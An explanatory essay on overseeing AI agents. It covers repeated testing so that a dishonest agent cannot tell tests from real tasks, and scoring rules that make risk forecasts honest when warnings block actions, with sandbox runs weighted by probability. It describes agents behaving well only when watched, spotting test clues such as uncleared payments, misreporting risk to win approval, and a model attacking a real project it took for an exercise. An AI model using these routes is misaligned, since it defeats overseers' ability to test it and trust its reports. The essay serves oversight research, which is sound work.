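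This works even if the developer hasn't committed to a deployment rule. If the agent does remember earlier tasks, the developer can run a random number of tests so that the agent can't tell whether the next task is real, but then commitment is essential. The developer would only ever run up to some maximum number of tests, and after that many the agent knows that the next task is real. A developer who expects it to misbehave at that point has learned nothing from its earlier good behaviour.

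The agent may also see clues about whether a task is real. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen prove that enough tests will still expose the agent if every clue it might see in the real task also sometimes appears in tests. This condition is demanding. For example, if payments never actually clear in tests, an agent that can check them could behave perfectly until it finds one that has cleared. Current models sometimes notice such clues, as GPT-6 Astra did in its simulated hacking exercises.

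The model also leaves out mistakes by honest agents. An honest agent that errs in 1% of tests has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of ten tests and a 63% chance of failing at least one of 100. The developer would therefore need to allow a few failures, which would also make it easier for a dishonest agent to pass.

The other problem is that an agent may be careless because it thinks nothing is real. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while describing the people involved as part of an exercise. The dishonest agent in the model cares only about real results, so it behaves well in anything it knows to be a test and is tempted to misbehave only when a task might be real. An agent that has learned to treat simulations as harmless behaves worse when it thinks it is in one, so it might behave worse in real tasks that look like simulations. Developers who make tests and real tasks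 hard to tell apart should therefore penalise harm in a test exactly as they would real harm.

### Why scoring fails when a warning stops the action

An overseer can also let the action run and score the agent's forecast against the result. Under the squared penalty described earlier, an agent that cares only about its score does best by reporting the risk it believes there is. But if the overseer heeds a warning and stops the action, there is no result to score the forecast against.

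Scoring forecasts only for actions that run fails in two opposite ways, one of which is to reward the agent for understating risk. Suppose the overseer approves any action with a reported risk of 5% or less, and the agent doesn't care which actions go ahead. Under one scheme, the agent earns a point for each action that runs, minus the squared error of its forecast. If an action's risk is 30%, an agent that reports this honestly earns nothing because the action is blocked, but an agent that reports 5% earns 0.73 points on average.

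If the scheme has no starting point and only subtracts the squared error, the agent has the opposite incentive. For an action with a 4% risk, it loses 0.038 on average by reporting honestly and nothing by warning, so it will warn about every action that isn't perfectly safe. The developer's choice of zero point on the scoring scale could make an agent far too bold or far too timid.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar failure when an expert advises a company choosing between two investments. An earlier forecast gave solar power a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind power a two-fifths chance. The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. The company scores the expert on how much the expert's forecast improves on the earlier one, but only for the investment it makes.

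If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert scores zero because the wind forecast needed no correction. If the expert says that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect a score of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company then makes the worse investment, even though the expert had no preference between wind and solar.

An overseer who needs only the right decision can avoid this by giving the agent the same payoff they receive. In the running example, that is 1 for a harmless action that runs, −19 for a harmful one that runs and 0 for a blocked one. The agent then does best by saying "safe" exactly when the risk is at most 5%. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a suitable score for recommendations exists for a broad class of decision-makers, including any who maximise their average payoff.

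This score gives the agent no reason to be accurate about blocked actions. It could report a 6% risk as 60% without lowering its score. A developer who wants to know which of ten blocked migrations is worth repairing needs more accurate estimates.

### Running some blocked actions anyway

Chen, Kash and colleagues show that a decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for every action must give each action some chance of being taken. Their proof compares two experts who disagree only about an action that the decision-maker will never take. If both give the same forecast, they expect the same score, so the scoring rule can't make honesty the single best choice for both.

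The overseer can fix this by occasionally taking the unwanted action and giving its score more weight. Suppose the overseer randomly chooses 5% of the actions the agent warns about and runs them in a sandbox, a closed copy of the system where damage doesn't matter. The overseer then multiplies each of those scores by 1/0.05 = 20. On average, the weighted scores add up to the same total as if the overseer had run and scored every action the agent warned about.

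The agent can no longer improve its score by getting an action blocked or approved. If the risk is 30%, its average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.27 for reporting 5% and 0.70 for reporting certain harm. In the earlier example of rare harm, for every thousand actions, an agent with the same tolerance as the overseer gave 135 warnings, so the overseer would need about seven sandbox runs.

Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is more likely to mark, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and making the less likely ones count for more.

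The weights make individual scores vary widely. An agent that forecasts a 30% chance of harm usually loses nothing, but when the overseer tests the action, the agent loses 1.8 if the action proves harmless and 9.8 if it does harm. The average loss is still 0.21. The theory assumes that only the average matters to the agent, but in training, this variation would slow learning.

The theory also assumes that the expert doesn't care which action the decision-maker takes, which is hardly true of an agent that wants approval. If approval is worth 1 to the agent and the penalty is w times the squared error, reporting 5% for an action with a risk of θ raises its expected penalty by w(θ − 0.05)². At w = 100, the agent will report risks of up to 15% as 5%, and at w = 10,000, only risks of up to 6%. The overseer could instead compensate the agent for approvals it loses by warning, an approach that Chen,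 Kash and colleagues credit to Boutilier in a somewhat different setting. The overseer would then need to know what an approval is worth to the agent, because too much compensation would again produce needless warnings.

How much a sandbox reveals depends on how closely it resembles the real system. Running `prisma migrate diff` in a sandbox would have exposed the danger if the sandbox had put a copy of the live database at the live address, because the copy would have lost its tables. A sandbox can't show how customers will react to an email, or whether a colleague will need a deleted file next month. If a sandbox reveals only half of the harm an action would do, the agent gets its best score by reporting half the true risk. The overseer could correct for this by doubling every forecast, but only if the sandbox misses the same share of every kind of harm.

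When no sandbox is realistic enough, the overseer would have to run some of the blocked actions for real. Chen, Kash and colleagues acknowledge that a decision-maker who does this may end up taking their least preferred action. If the overseer ran 5% of blocked actions that each had a 30% risk of harm, and the harm was 20 times as large as the gain from a finished task, the overseer would lose 0.25 times that gain per warning on average, which may be acceptable. For an irreversible disaster 10,000 times as large as the gain, the average loss would be 150 times the gain per warning.

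The overseer could reduce the chance of a real run to one in 10,000, which would lower the expected loss to 0.30. But at 135 warnings per thousand actions, the agent would then receive a score for a warning only about once in 74,000 actions, and each run that produced a score would have a 30% chance of causing the disaster.
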